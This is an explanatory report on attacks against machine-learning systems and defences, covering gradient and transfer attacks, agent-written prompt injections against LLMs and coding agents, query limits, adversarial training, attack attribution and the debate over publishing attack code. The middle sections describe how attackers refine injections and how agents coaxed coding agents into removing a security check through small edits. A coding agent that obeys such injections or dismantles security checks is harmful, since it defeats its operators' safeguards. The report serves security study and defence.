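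The researchers chose a version that succeeded in three of the six cases and tried it on two sets of 100 cases each. On one set, the original method succeeded against the defended model in 2% of cases and the new version in 90%. Much of that improvement was unrelated to the defence, since success against the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%. The new version still needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases with the defence as without it.

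The version with the lowest loss, 0.245, didn't succeed in any of the six cases, while the chosen version had a loss of 0.344. The attack had to make the model write an exact command, so a low average loss doesn't help if the model gets one important token wrong. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran every finished attack to see what the model did, and used the loss only to rank versions that had all failed. A criminal using an agent would need a similar check, and so would need access to a copy of the target or something close to it.

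### Attacks on targets with hidden internals

Claudini's methods need the gradient of the model they attack, which Panfilov and colleagues give as one reason to expect little serious misuse. The methods worked on models they hadn't been developed on, but the researchers reran the search with full access to each new model rather than reusing a string found on another. An attacker without access to a chatbot's internals would have to run the search on a surrogate and hope that the resulting string also worked on the chatbot.

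Shilov and colleagues measured transfer with a different kind of attack, which produces readable text. They trained a small language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when a target obeyed. One such attacker had practised on a version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B that was trained to resist injections. The researchers then sent its injections, unchanged, to other models:

| Target | Attack success rate |
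|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 43% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |

So an attacker who prepares everything offline could succeed often or hardly ever, depending on the target. Practising on the real target helps. An attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Luna itself succeeded against it 36% of the time, while those trained on other models never succeeded more than 6% of the time in the same test. But each training run involved about 99,000 trial injections, and a company might notice that many coming from one customer.

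Agents that reason about their failures can succeed with far fewer attempts. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents attack the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, each running on three language models. The attackers could see the tools their targets used but not the models' internals or private instructions. Before each attack, the attacking agent had to write down why it expected the attack to work and what result would disprove that explanation. It kept an explanation only after several tests had supported it. One that it kept was that a target may refuse to remove a security check outright but will make a series of small edits that together remove it.

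The attackers made at most 100 attempts in each setting. They then tried each new case once, using the explanations they had kept, and succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average. The best of five other automated methods, *AutoRISE* (2026), succeeded in 32.8%. In AutoRISE, an agent repeatedly rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and keeps each change only if the program's score improves. It appears to require only the target's replies, so its role for hidden models is roughly the same as Claudini's for open ones.

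The comparison between explanations and attack programs wasn't quite even, because Mao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to discover their own attacks and a different model, Qwen-3.7-Max, for the other methods. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that explanations are more useful. They also replayed the attacks that came with their three test collections, with no search. In the results they list, this averaged about 37%, better than AutoRISE. On one collection, the replayed attacks did slightly better than the ones the agents discovered.

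Writing an attack, testing it and revising it therefore works without access to a model's internals, provided that the agent gets feedback on how well each attempt went. In all these trials the researchers supplied that feedback. Mao and colleagues' agents got a verdict on every attempt and a record of what the target had done, and they attacked a fresh copy of the target each time. A spammer's agent would learn only whether a message reached the inbox, and might lose the account it was using for the tests.

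## Tests of defences and surveys of those who defend

Before the real mailing, a spammer has to learn something about the mail provider's filter, perhaps build a surrogate for it, and try out some messages. The provider can make each of these steps harder, and it decides how much feedback he gets.

### Hiding the scores

*Attacks against machine learning an overview* advises designers of detection systems to give little feedback, delay it, and avoid returning confidence values or detailed error codes. Without a score, a spammer whose message still goes to junk can't tell whether his last edit helped. Proofpoint revealed this information by leaving scores in message headers.

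Some systems reveal even less. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, when or why. The phishing detector behind their 2022 data is one example. To learn how the detector had classified a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether the page's address appeared on a blocklist.

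Hiding scores doesn't stop attacks that need only labels. Dreadnode includes two of these, Boundary and HopSkipJump, in its testing software. Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer without access to scores, and it took only about 3,000 test messages to find words that got half of the blocked spam past one filter. Kaspersky's researchers trained surrogates using only labels and a list of the features, and their attacks still worked on the original network. Hiding scores mostly forces an attacker to send more queries, so it helps most if the owner also limits queries.

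### Keeping part of the model secret

An attack prepared on a surrogate transfers only if the surrogate resembles the target, so owners can protect themselves by keeping their training data, features or design secret. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites a 2021 evaluation by Richards and colleagues in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. One success in three might be enough for a spammer, but probably not for someone who has a single chance to pass a face check.

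Secrecy is less effective when many companies start from the same public model. Image systems often begin with a network trained on the public ImageNet collection, which makes part of their design easy to guess. An attacker can also prepare an attack on many surrogate models at once. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that this method defeated most of the changes Google tried in Magika, but failed when the input was scrambled with a secret key.

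*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* also argues that copying a whole model through queries is rarely worthwhile, because the copy can't be better than the original. Copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages. But an attacker who only wants a model to practise on doesn't need a complete copy. The Berkeley researchers who attacked Google Translate needed only a surrogate good enough to find sentences that the real service would translate badly. And if Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese companies is right, some businesses think large-scale copying is worthwhile.

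### Limiting queries and linking accounts

A provider can limit how many test messages each account may send. Lowd and Meek's attack on one spam filter needed 3,083 queries, which would take a spammer 31 days using one account with a limit of 100 a day. With 31 accounts, he could finish in a day, and if each account cost a dollar, the limit would add only $31 to his costs.

The limit therefore works better if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. The provider might require a payment card, or look for accounts that send nearly identical messages, and then close the whole group. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends comparing what customers do with what they would normally need. For example, a translation customer who appears to live in France but sends text in many languages other than French may be copying the model. The customer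 could instead be a linguist, so a person should probably check before closing the account.

A patient attacker can spread queries across many accounts so that each one looks ordinary. Anthropic says the companies it accused did this. Some attacks need so few queries that a query limit hardly affects them. Kaspersky's phishing team won its competition with 320 queries, and an attacker with a good surrogate model may need only a handful.

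### Training the model on attacks

In *adversarial training*, owners run an attack toolkit against their own model, label the altered inputs correctly and add them to the training data. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, making a model robust (hard to fool) can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on normal inputs, because they ignore weak clues that are useful but easy to fake.

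The paper estimates when robustness is worth this loss of accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

z = A × p

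With A = 95% and p = 1%, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Magika lost two percentage points when Google trained it on slightly altered files. By this formula, that loss would be worthwhile only if at least 2% of files were attacks.

The answer changes if an attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. A bank that approves a bad loan can often recover some of the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

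z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model needs to be only about 86% accurate.

Both formulas leave out the extra cost of training and assume that adversarial training works against whatever attackers try next, but in Google's tests it didn't. elShehaby and Matrawy think attackers could rarely use gradients against network intrusion detection, and they consider most defences against gradient attacks in that field expensive for what they achieve.

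### Facebook's layered spam system

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook with text that tempts people to click on a link. In most research papers he would face a single classifier that examines the post and immediately reveals its decision. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's owner, Meta, explain that such a classifier is only the last of four layers:

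| Layer | What it checks | Examples of what it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is acting | Scripts, bots, browser extensions |
| Access | Whether the user got access legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | How the account behaves | Spam, fake engagement, bulk copying of data |
| Application | What the post contains | Nudity, hate speech, terrorism |

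The automation layer works whether or not the sender has logged in, but a spammer who gets past it still needs an account to post anything. To reach many people, he then has to act differently from normal users, for example by posting faster, and the activity layer looks for such differences. If these layers work well, most of the violations left for the application layer, where deep learning is most useful, are small in scale and come from real users.

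The layers share information. If an account looks suspicious but not enough to block, Facebook may let it act less often. Another component chooses the response, which could be a ban, a test to prove the user is human, or no action for the moment. Two identical posts may get different responses for reasons outside the spammer's control, so he can't easily learn from his failures.

This insider's description of the design doesn't measure how much spam it stops. In a made-up example where each of the four layers misses 20% of spam, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would get past all four if their misses were unrelated, but 20% would get through if every layer missed the same messages. A spammer would therefore look for something that helps get past several layers at once, such as a hijacked account with a long and ordinary history.

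Layers may also depend on one another, as in Gmail, where fooling Magika kept a file away from the PDF scanner.

### Identifying the tool from the attack

Researchers have tried to work out which algorithm or toolkit produced an adversarial example, much as investigators can often recognise malware they have seen before. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) expect this to be useful because many attackers will choose convenient tools, such as public code. A defender could then learn to recognise the common tools instead of trying to stop every possible attack.

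To identify the tool behind an attack, researchers usually make thousands of adversarial examples with known tools and train a classifier to name the tool that made each one. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a MITRE study, used three attacks adapted from CleverHans. On small photographs, its classifier identified the right attack 50% to 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but sometimes failed completely to identify the attack's settings. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) had some success identifying settings from statistical patterns among pixels.

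An altered image consists of the original plus a small change, and the change is much easier to classify on its own. Defenders rarely have the original to subtract, so Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, estimated the original by compressing the altered image as a JPEG, which tends to remove the change. They then subtracted this estimate from the altered image to get a rough copy of the change, which they called a fingerprint.

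They tested 17 combinations of attack and strength, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Accuracy with four more strengths |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | 99.4% | 97% |
| The JPEG fingerprint | 85% | 72% |
| The altered image itself | 55% | Not reported |

The extra strengths all belonged to one attack and were close together, so they were hard to distinguish. Smaller changes were also generally harder to classify. An attacker who makes large changes because nobody will inspect the file may therefore be easier to identify than one who follows the research convention of changing as little as possible.

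It is harder to identify which attack was used on text. Asthana and colleagues collected 1.5 million successful attacks made with the toolkits TextAttack and OpenAttack. Their basic classifier distinguished attacked text from normal text 91.7% of the time and identified the attack used 66.7% of the time.

Even 91.7% accuracy would be too low for screening all of a provider's mail. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 messages are adversarial, and the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. It would flag about 92 adversarial messages and about 8,300 normal ones, so only about 1% of the flagged messages would be attacks. Such a classifier is more useful to an investigator who already has a suspicious message.

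### Attacks the classifier hasn't seen

These classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they can't correctly name an attack that isn't on it. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in naming eight attacks on network intrusion detectors, but warns that this result doesn't apply to unseen methods. Nicholson and Emanuele left unknown attacks to future work, and Dotter and colleagues gave their classifier no "unknown" option.

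Research on a similar problem, identifying which AI model generated an image, gives some idea of what to expect. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on images from 17 generators and tested it on those generators and 10 others. It was 95.8% accurate on the familiar generators. Its confidence scores also helped it reject images from unfamiliar ones, and it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a combined measure of both tasks. It did worst on modified versions of familiar generators, which it mistook with high confidence for related generators from its training set.

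If attack software behaves similarly, a classifier might attribute a modified TextAttack recipe to the original. That could still help show which recipe the attacker started from, but it wouldn't identify the attacker, since thousands of people download the same toolkits.

Detecting an attack generalises to unfamiliar methods better than identifying the method does. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained an image detector on the fast gradient sign method alone. The detector then recognised several related gradient attacks with 99.8% average accuracy. Detectors trained on two other methods scored about 94% on a less similar attack, measured by F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. All of these attacks used gradients, so the test doesn't show how well such detectors would recognise a blurred logo or a hand-written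 disguise.

This research could eventually help determine whether criminals compute gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be completely certain would be to ask the attacker.

### Testing with the attackers' tools

Defenders can use attack toolkits to look for weaknesses before attackers find them. Dreadnode says that a tester connects its software to a model and supplies a real input that the model classifies correctly. The software searches for an altered version that the model labels differently, then reports how much it changed the input and how many queries it used. For text, it also shows which words it altered.

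Dreadnode considers a model exposed if a tiny change to the input and a few queries are enough to fool it. It considers the model safe if the attack needs more queries than the owner allows, or has to corrupt the input visibly. The visibility condition makes sense for a road sign, where a person might notice the damage, but it is less reassuring for a malware detector or a spam filter, because an attacker may be willing to make large changes.

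A gradient attack can also fail merely because the defence hides the gradient, as defensive distillation did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found this problem among nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. The researchers developed three ways to attack defences that hide the gradient, and circumvented seven of the nine. A company that had run only the standard attacks would have wrongly trusted most of these defences.

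A toolkit may contain a bad implementation too, so a tester should try more than one toolkit. Attacks that need only the model's output labels are a useful check, because if they succeed where a gradient attack failed, the gradient attack probably failed for technical reasons.

The tester should also adapt the attack to the defence, as a determined attacker would. Dreadnode lists JPEG compression as a defence that can remove small changes, but Nicholson and Emanuele point out that attackers can design changes to survive it. A company that tested Shilov and colleagues' defence with only the unmodified attack would have concluded that it was almost completely safe, but an agent's rewritten version of the attack usually succeeded.

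Adapting attacks takes skilled work, which is presumably why many companies would rather download a test and run it. If the attack fails, they learn only that this version didn't work with these settings and this much computing power. They learn more from a successful attack, if the altered input would still serve a real attacker's purpose.

### What practitioners say about attacks

The newest survey of practitioners, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is also one of the smallest. Its 12 respondents were professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference.

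This is only weak evidence because it comes from 12 people. The p-values for the two measures of security background were 0.017 and 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers ran six such tests, and a standard correction for that would lower the threshold to about 0.008, which neither result meets.

The result fits with larger and older studies, several of which Apruzzese and colleagues summarise. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies and found that most didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. The companies worried most about poisoning. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 practitioners in 2021, and many developers admitted that they had never thought about securing their models. A year later, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general reaction was "Why do so?"

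These answers may reflect experience as well as ignorance, since few companies seem to have noticed an attack. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) says that an earlier survey by the same researchers found real cases of both poisoning and evasion, but not many. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but nothing in these surveys suggests that this happened.

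Practitioners may also be poor judges of whether they have escaped attack or just failed to notice it. Grosse and colleagues asked them to rate how detectable attacks are on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50, and the researchers found them too uninformative to use.

It is harder to say how many companies test their models. Only six of the 28 companies in the 2020 survey were ready to assign staff to making models robust, which suggests that regular testing was rare at the time. Attitudes may have changed since chatbots became common, but the 2026 survey is far too small to show whether they have.

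### How much outsiders can reach

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about what people outside their companies could do with their models. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could send queries and see the outputs, and a quarter (25.1%) said outsiders had no access. Another quarter left at least one of these questions unanswered. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, though many published attacks assume it.

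The researchers compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need, using earlier reviews of the research:

| Queries | Practitioners allowing this many | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-copying papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
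| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while the attacks in most of the evasion papers use a number in between. The mismatch is smaller than it first appears, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, and about 24% of the practitioners allowed more than 1,000. Companies with no limit could introduce one fairly easily.

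Direct access to training data was rare, at 6.6%. But an attacker may not need it, because many companies collect data from public sources, where someone could poison it beforehand. Among practitioners who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, more than 40% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took over three quarters of it from there. Most poisoning papers assume that the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the data, but few practitioners took a share in that range from public sources, as they usually took none, a little or a great deal.

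Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) adapted models made by someone else, which would help an attacker choose a similar surrogate. Knowing about AI security didn't seem to affect how much access they gave outsiders. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or type of product may matter more, since a company that sells predictions has to let its customers send queries.

Most of the participants were from Europe and North America, and the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts and online groups. The answers cover only access that practitioners knew about, so they could miss unintended access, such as the scores that Proofpoint published, presumably without meaning to.

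### Whether ordinary security is enough

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most companies should improve their ordinary security before they pay for robust models. An attacker usually has to break into a company to get white-box access, and by then probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's medical scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. In the tax fraud that got past face recognition, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have been safer than relying on their faces.

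The paper also recommends that experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they examine 300 randomly chosen messages from the inbox and find no attacks, attacks are unlikely to make up more than 1% of the inbox, because at a 1% share the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Random checks would also cover messages that the filter confidently accepted, where the 2022 phishing study missed errors.

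Another suggestion is to digitally sign each training example and its label, so that any later change becomes obvious. This would stop someone from altering the stored data, but not Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes, because the owner would label the harmful messages correctly and then sign them.

The paper makes exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. It also says robust models are useful after a data theft, or when customers receive a copy of the model that they can take apart, as happened with Cylance. It concedes that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

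Google's Gmail study suggests that this can already happen, since fooling Magika was easier than hiding malware from the right scanner. AI agents may make such cases more common by reducing the work involved. They have already broken some published defences for a few dollars per defence.

The two positions are compatible because the protection a model needs depends on what it controls and who can study it. A spam filter that runs on the provider's own servers, reveals no scores and sits behind account checks may not need much more than ordinary security. A model that attackers can download, or one that decides whether other checks take place, needs protection of its own. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are valuable, because such attackers are more common than those who know everything.

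## Whether publishing attack code helps attackers or defenders

Companies can test their models with published attack software, but criminals can download the same software. Researchers therefore disagree about whether and when to release the code for a new attack.

### The case for release

Supporters of publishing attack code argue that nobody knows whether a defence works until someone has tried hard to break it. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says that no standard set of tests is enough, because each defence needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Carlini, who worked on Google's Gmail study, says he has co-written more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined. If so few people do this work, publishing the code at least lets others repeat it.

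The field's record supports his view. According to Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), researchers spent much of the past decade on improvised defences that seemed effective until later evaluations showed that most were flawed. Schwinn and colleagues think research on language models may be repeating this pattern.

Releasing code also helps people find mistakes in the research. Apruzzese and colleagues call for a "just culture", in which people accept that mistakes will happen, look for their causes in how the work is organised, and learn from them. Machine learning research moves fast and reviewers miss errors in experiments, but later researchers can correct those errors if they have the code. Only half of the papers Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed had released their code. Pintor and colleagues found a fault in four popular attack libraries that would have been much harder to find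 if the code had been private.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks the designers of defences to release their code and trained models, partly because a short conference paper rarely has room for every detail. Releasing a defence is often less risky than releasing an attack, because many published defences don't protect any product. A researcher can therefore support releasing defences and still want to keep attack code private.

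Another argument for publishing is that secrecy favours the strongest attackers. Panfilov and colleagues released all the attacks their agents discovered, reasoning that the weaknesses already exist and that silence helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. A well-funded group can pay experts to rebuild an attack from a written description, but a small company that wants to test its spam filter probably can't.

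### The case for restraint

Many criminals can't pay experts either, so published code may help them too. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an attack but not to discover it.

Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers release. An idea on its own is most useful to experts who had nearly found it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. A trained model is most useful to people who lack the resources to train their own. For example, Shilov and colleagues trained attacker models to write prompt injections, and each model needed about 99,000 trial injections. Anyone with a copy of one could skip those trials.

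Six years before Panfilov and colleagues, Shevlane and Dafoe considered the argument that attackers would find the weaknesses anyway. They replied that this may be true of the most capable attackers, such as governments, but that many attackers are less capable. They also rejected the excuse that another research team would soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

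The benefit to defenders depends on whether they can fix the problem and how easily the fix spreads. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, so warning them does limited good. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases.

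However, most of its examples involve AI that deceives people. An attack on a spam filter is different because the mail provider can change the filter for all its customers at once. But the repair may not last, because nobody has found a way to remove the underlying weakness to adversarial examples. For example, Cylance quickly blocked the text that Skylight had found, but the CERT Coordination Center expected similar attacks to keep working. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

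### Why the time needed for a repair matters

In an invented example, 100 spammers want to get past a filter. Five can devise a certain attack themselves, 35 can use it only if someone publishes the code, and 60 can't use it even with the code. Without publication, the provider would take 200 days to find and fix the weakness.

If researchers say nothing, five spammers can attack for 200 days, a total of 1,000 spammer-days. If researchers publish the code, 40 spammers can attack until the provider finishes the repair. The total is then 400 spammer-days if the repair takes ten days, but 4,000 if it takes 100. Publishing therefore reduces the total only if the repair takes less than 25 days.

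Warning the provider privately does better than either. If the repair takes ten days, five spammers can use the attack for ten days each, or 50 spammer-days in total, and the researchers can publish afterwards. A private warning fails if the provider ignores it, and it doesn't help other providers whose filters have the same weakness.

Whether to publish is hardest to decide when nobody can repair the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason for caution, while Carlini sees it as a reason to publish immediately. His main example is Glaze, a program that adds slight noise to artists' pictures to stop people from training models on them. Carlini and others found ways to remove the noise. Artists can't change pictures that strangers have already saved, so each day of delay would have led more artists to post pictures that Glaze couldn't protect.

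Carlini's own history suggests that the decision to publish an attack depends on more than whether the flaw can be repaired. As a student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment. He kept it secret for four years because the university would have been slow to repair the old system and students couldn't stop using it. Artists, by contrast, can stop relying on Glaze once they hear that it doesn't work. The two sides of the debate are closer than they seem if the test is whether the people at risk can act on the news. Someone whose mail provider has a weak filter can switch providers, but that helps only if the new provider's filter is better.

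### What open models and attack libraries show

Google made Gmail easier to attack by publishing Magika. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues that such openness also lets security researchers study real systems and develop better defences. But the researchers behind this study worked for Google and might have got access to the model even if it had been private. The study is therefore stronger evidence that openness helps attackers than that it was necessary for the repair. Outsiders might have found the weakness first, though, if Google's staff hadn't looked for it.

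The experiment by Panfilov and colleagues is more direct evidence about code, because agents wrote much better attacks when they had a library of earlier ones. The agents without the library still had internet access, although the researchers didn't tell them to search for earlier methods. Claude found one online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the method it already had. Tested code in one place therefore seems much more useful than descriptions scattered across the internet.

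That advantage would help criminals and defenders alike. But these methods need access to the model's internals, which the model's owner always has and an attacker usually doesn't. Publishing this kind of code therefore probably favours defenders of private models. It is less favourable to people who use a public model, because an attacker can run the code on an identical copy.

### Public hacking tools in criminal campaigns

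There is much more evidence about conventional hacking tools, which security professionals have argued over for years. Critics say free tools save criminals the work of writing their own. Supporters say the tools train newcomers and let companies test their defences.

Litvak (2020, *VB2020*), a researcher at the security company Intezer, tried to find out how often criminals use such tools. He compiled dozens of public code libraries in many ways, recorded the patterns they left in the finished programs, and searched for those patterns in Intezer's malware database. He found borrowed code that earlier reports on the same attackers hadn't mentioned.

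Gridinsoft's *Hackers are increasingly using open source tools for attacks* says the study covered 129 tools, whose users ranged from government hacking groups to small-time fraudsters. PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* says the most widely adopted tools were libraries for injecting code into a computer's memory and programs for controlling a computer remotely.

TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports a separate count of the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. Of these, 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, two popular tools for authorised testing, which together made up a quarter of the total. The researchers behind the count partly attributed criminals' use of the tools to good documentation and graphical interfaces, which make them usable by fairly inexperienced attackers. That fits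 the idea of a Goldilocks zone.

This is strong evidence that criminals use published tools, but it doesn't show how much crime the tools cause. Some of these groups could have written or bought something similar. Litvak himself says there is very little evidence for either side of the debate.

Public tools also give defenders something to look for. Litvak's patterns can serve as detection rules for malware that contains the same libraries. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* says that some criminals use public tools unchanged, but that security products often detect the well-known ones. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to modify the tool, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

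### How far the comparison holds

The comparison works best for ordinary software that attackers have turned against AI systems. The person who disguised ransomware with metame and the group that resold access to AI accounts both used public programs, much as other criminals use Metasploit. The comparison also works fairly well for jailbreaks and prompt injections, since an attacker can copy text that worked on one system and paste it into another.

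The argument that publishing attack code helps attackers is weaker for gradient toolkits. A library that injects code into memory can work on many Windows computers with few changes, but a spammer with a gradient toolkit still has to adapt it to his target. This may be one reason there is no recorded case of a criminal using one. If AI agents can do the adapting, gradient toolkits will become more like conventional hacking tools.

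Knowing the code also helps defenders less than it does with malware. Malware often includes a borrowed library, which a scanner can recognise on the victim's computer. A gradient toolkit stays on the attacker's computer, so the defender receives only the altered message or file. Classifiers built to identify the toolkit from its output are much less reliable than a match with known code.

### Warnings, staged release and missing code

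The most common compromise between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing is to warn the owner first. Carlini and his colleagues found a way to copy part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before they published. Another team discovered the attack independently and published it a week later, so a much longer delay would have achieved little. Carlini's team also gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing an attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data.

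Researchers can also warn people who don't own the model. Carlini's group showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses from which developers downloaded training images, and put harmful images there. The group warned the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before the research came out.

When no product uses a defence, telling its designers about an attack before publication mainly serves to check the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke 13 published defences. The designers of all 13 received advance notice, and those of 12 replied and confirmed the results.

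In a staged release, researchers publish the less dangerous parts first. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared people would use them to write fake news and reviews. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news for research, published the code but at first gave the largest trained version only to researchers who asked for it. Both cases involved models rather than attack toolkits, but a trained attacker model could be released in the same way.

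Researchers can also publish their results without the attack code, as the Gmail team did to keep it out of malware campaigns. Google had already repaired Gmail, but other users of Magika might still have been exposed. Experts could probably rebuild the code, because the paper describes the method and the attack it came from is public. Withholding the code therefore mainly hinders people who couldn't rebuild it themselves, and it will be less effective if AI agents learn to rebuild it for them.

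### How the law reaches toolmakers

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) shows how US law might treat people who write or supply attack tools. It accuses members of Storm-2139, the group that sold access to Azure OpenAI, of violating several laws. The most relevant here are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing the technical controls that protect copyrighted works, which can include software.

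| Alleged conduct | Law | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Using Microsoft's computers without permission | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 4 suppliers, 7 users |
| Getting around access controls | Section 1201(a)(1) | 4 suppliers, 7 users |
| Making or supplying tools for this purpose | Section 1201(a)(2) | 5 suppliers |

The fifth supplier allegedly had a version of the group's proxy server for use with Google's cloud service. Microsoft doesn't accuse this person of entering its computers, so the claim about tools covers someone the first two claims don't. Microsoft says the tools claim alone entitles it to between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million.

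These are allegations, not court findings. They also depend on Microsoft's claim that the defendants designed the tools primarily to get around its controls. That claim would be harder to make about a general toolkit with many research uses, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, than about a program written to get into one company's service.

### What protects researchers

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Clarifies It Won't Charge Good-Faith Cybersecurity Research With Violating CFAA* (2022) explains. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and try to avoid harm. But Krebs on Security (2022) points out that the policy is not a defence in court and doesn't prevent a company from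 suing.

In 2024 the Copyright Office considered exempting research on AI trustworthiness from Section 1201 of the DMCA. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an advocacy group, cited a letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said fear of legal trouble was discouraging such work. The office refused the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office thought the researchers' problems came from the companies that control online platforms rather than from Section 1201.

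The refusal contained some good news for researchers. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office believes three common techniques don't violate Section 1201 by themselves: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. This view could also weaken the part of Microsoft's case about its content filters, although the group's alleged use of stolen keys went well beyond these techniques.

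Researchers who study bias or offensive output have less legal protection than those who look for security flaws, because existing exemptions mostly cover security. Some companies have made their own commitments to researchers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes a voluntary scheme, launched in January 2026, in which participating companies agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else sues over authorised work. Anthropic's policy lets researchers publish the flaws they find but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

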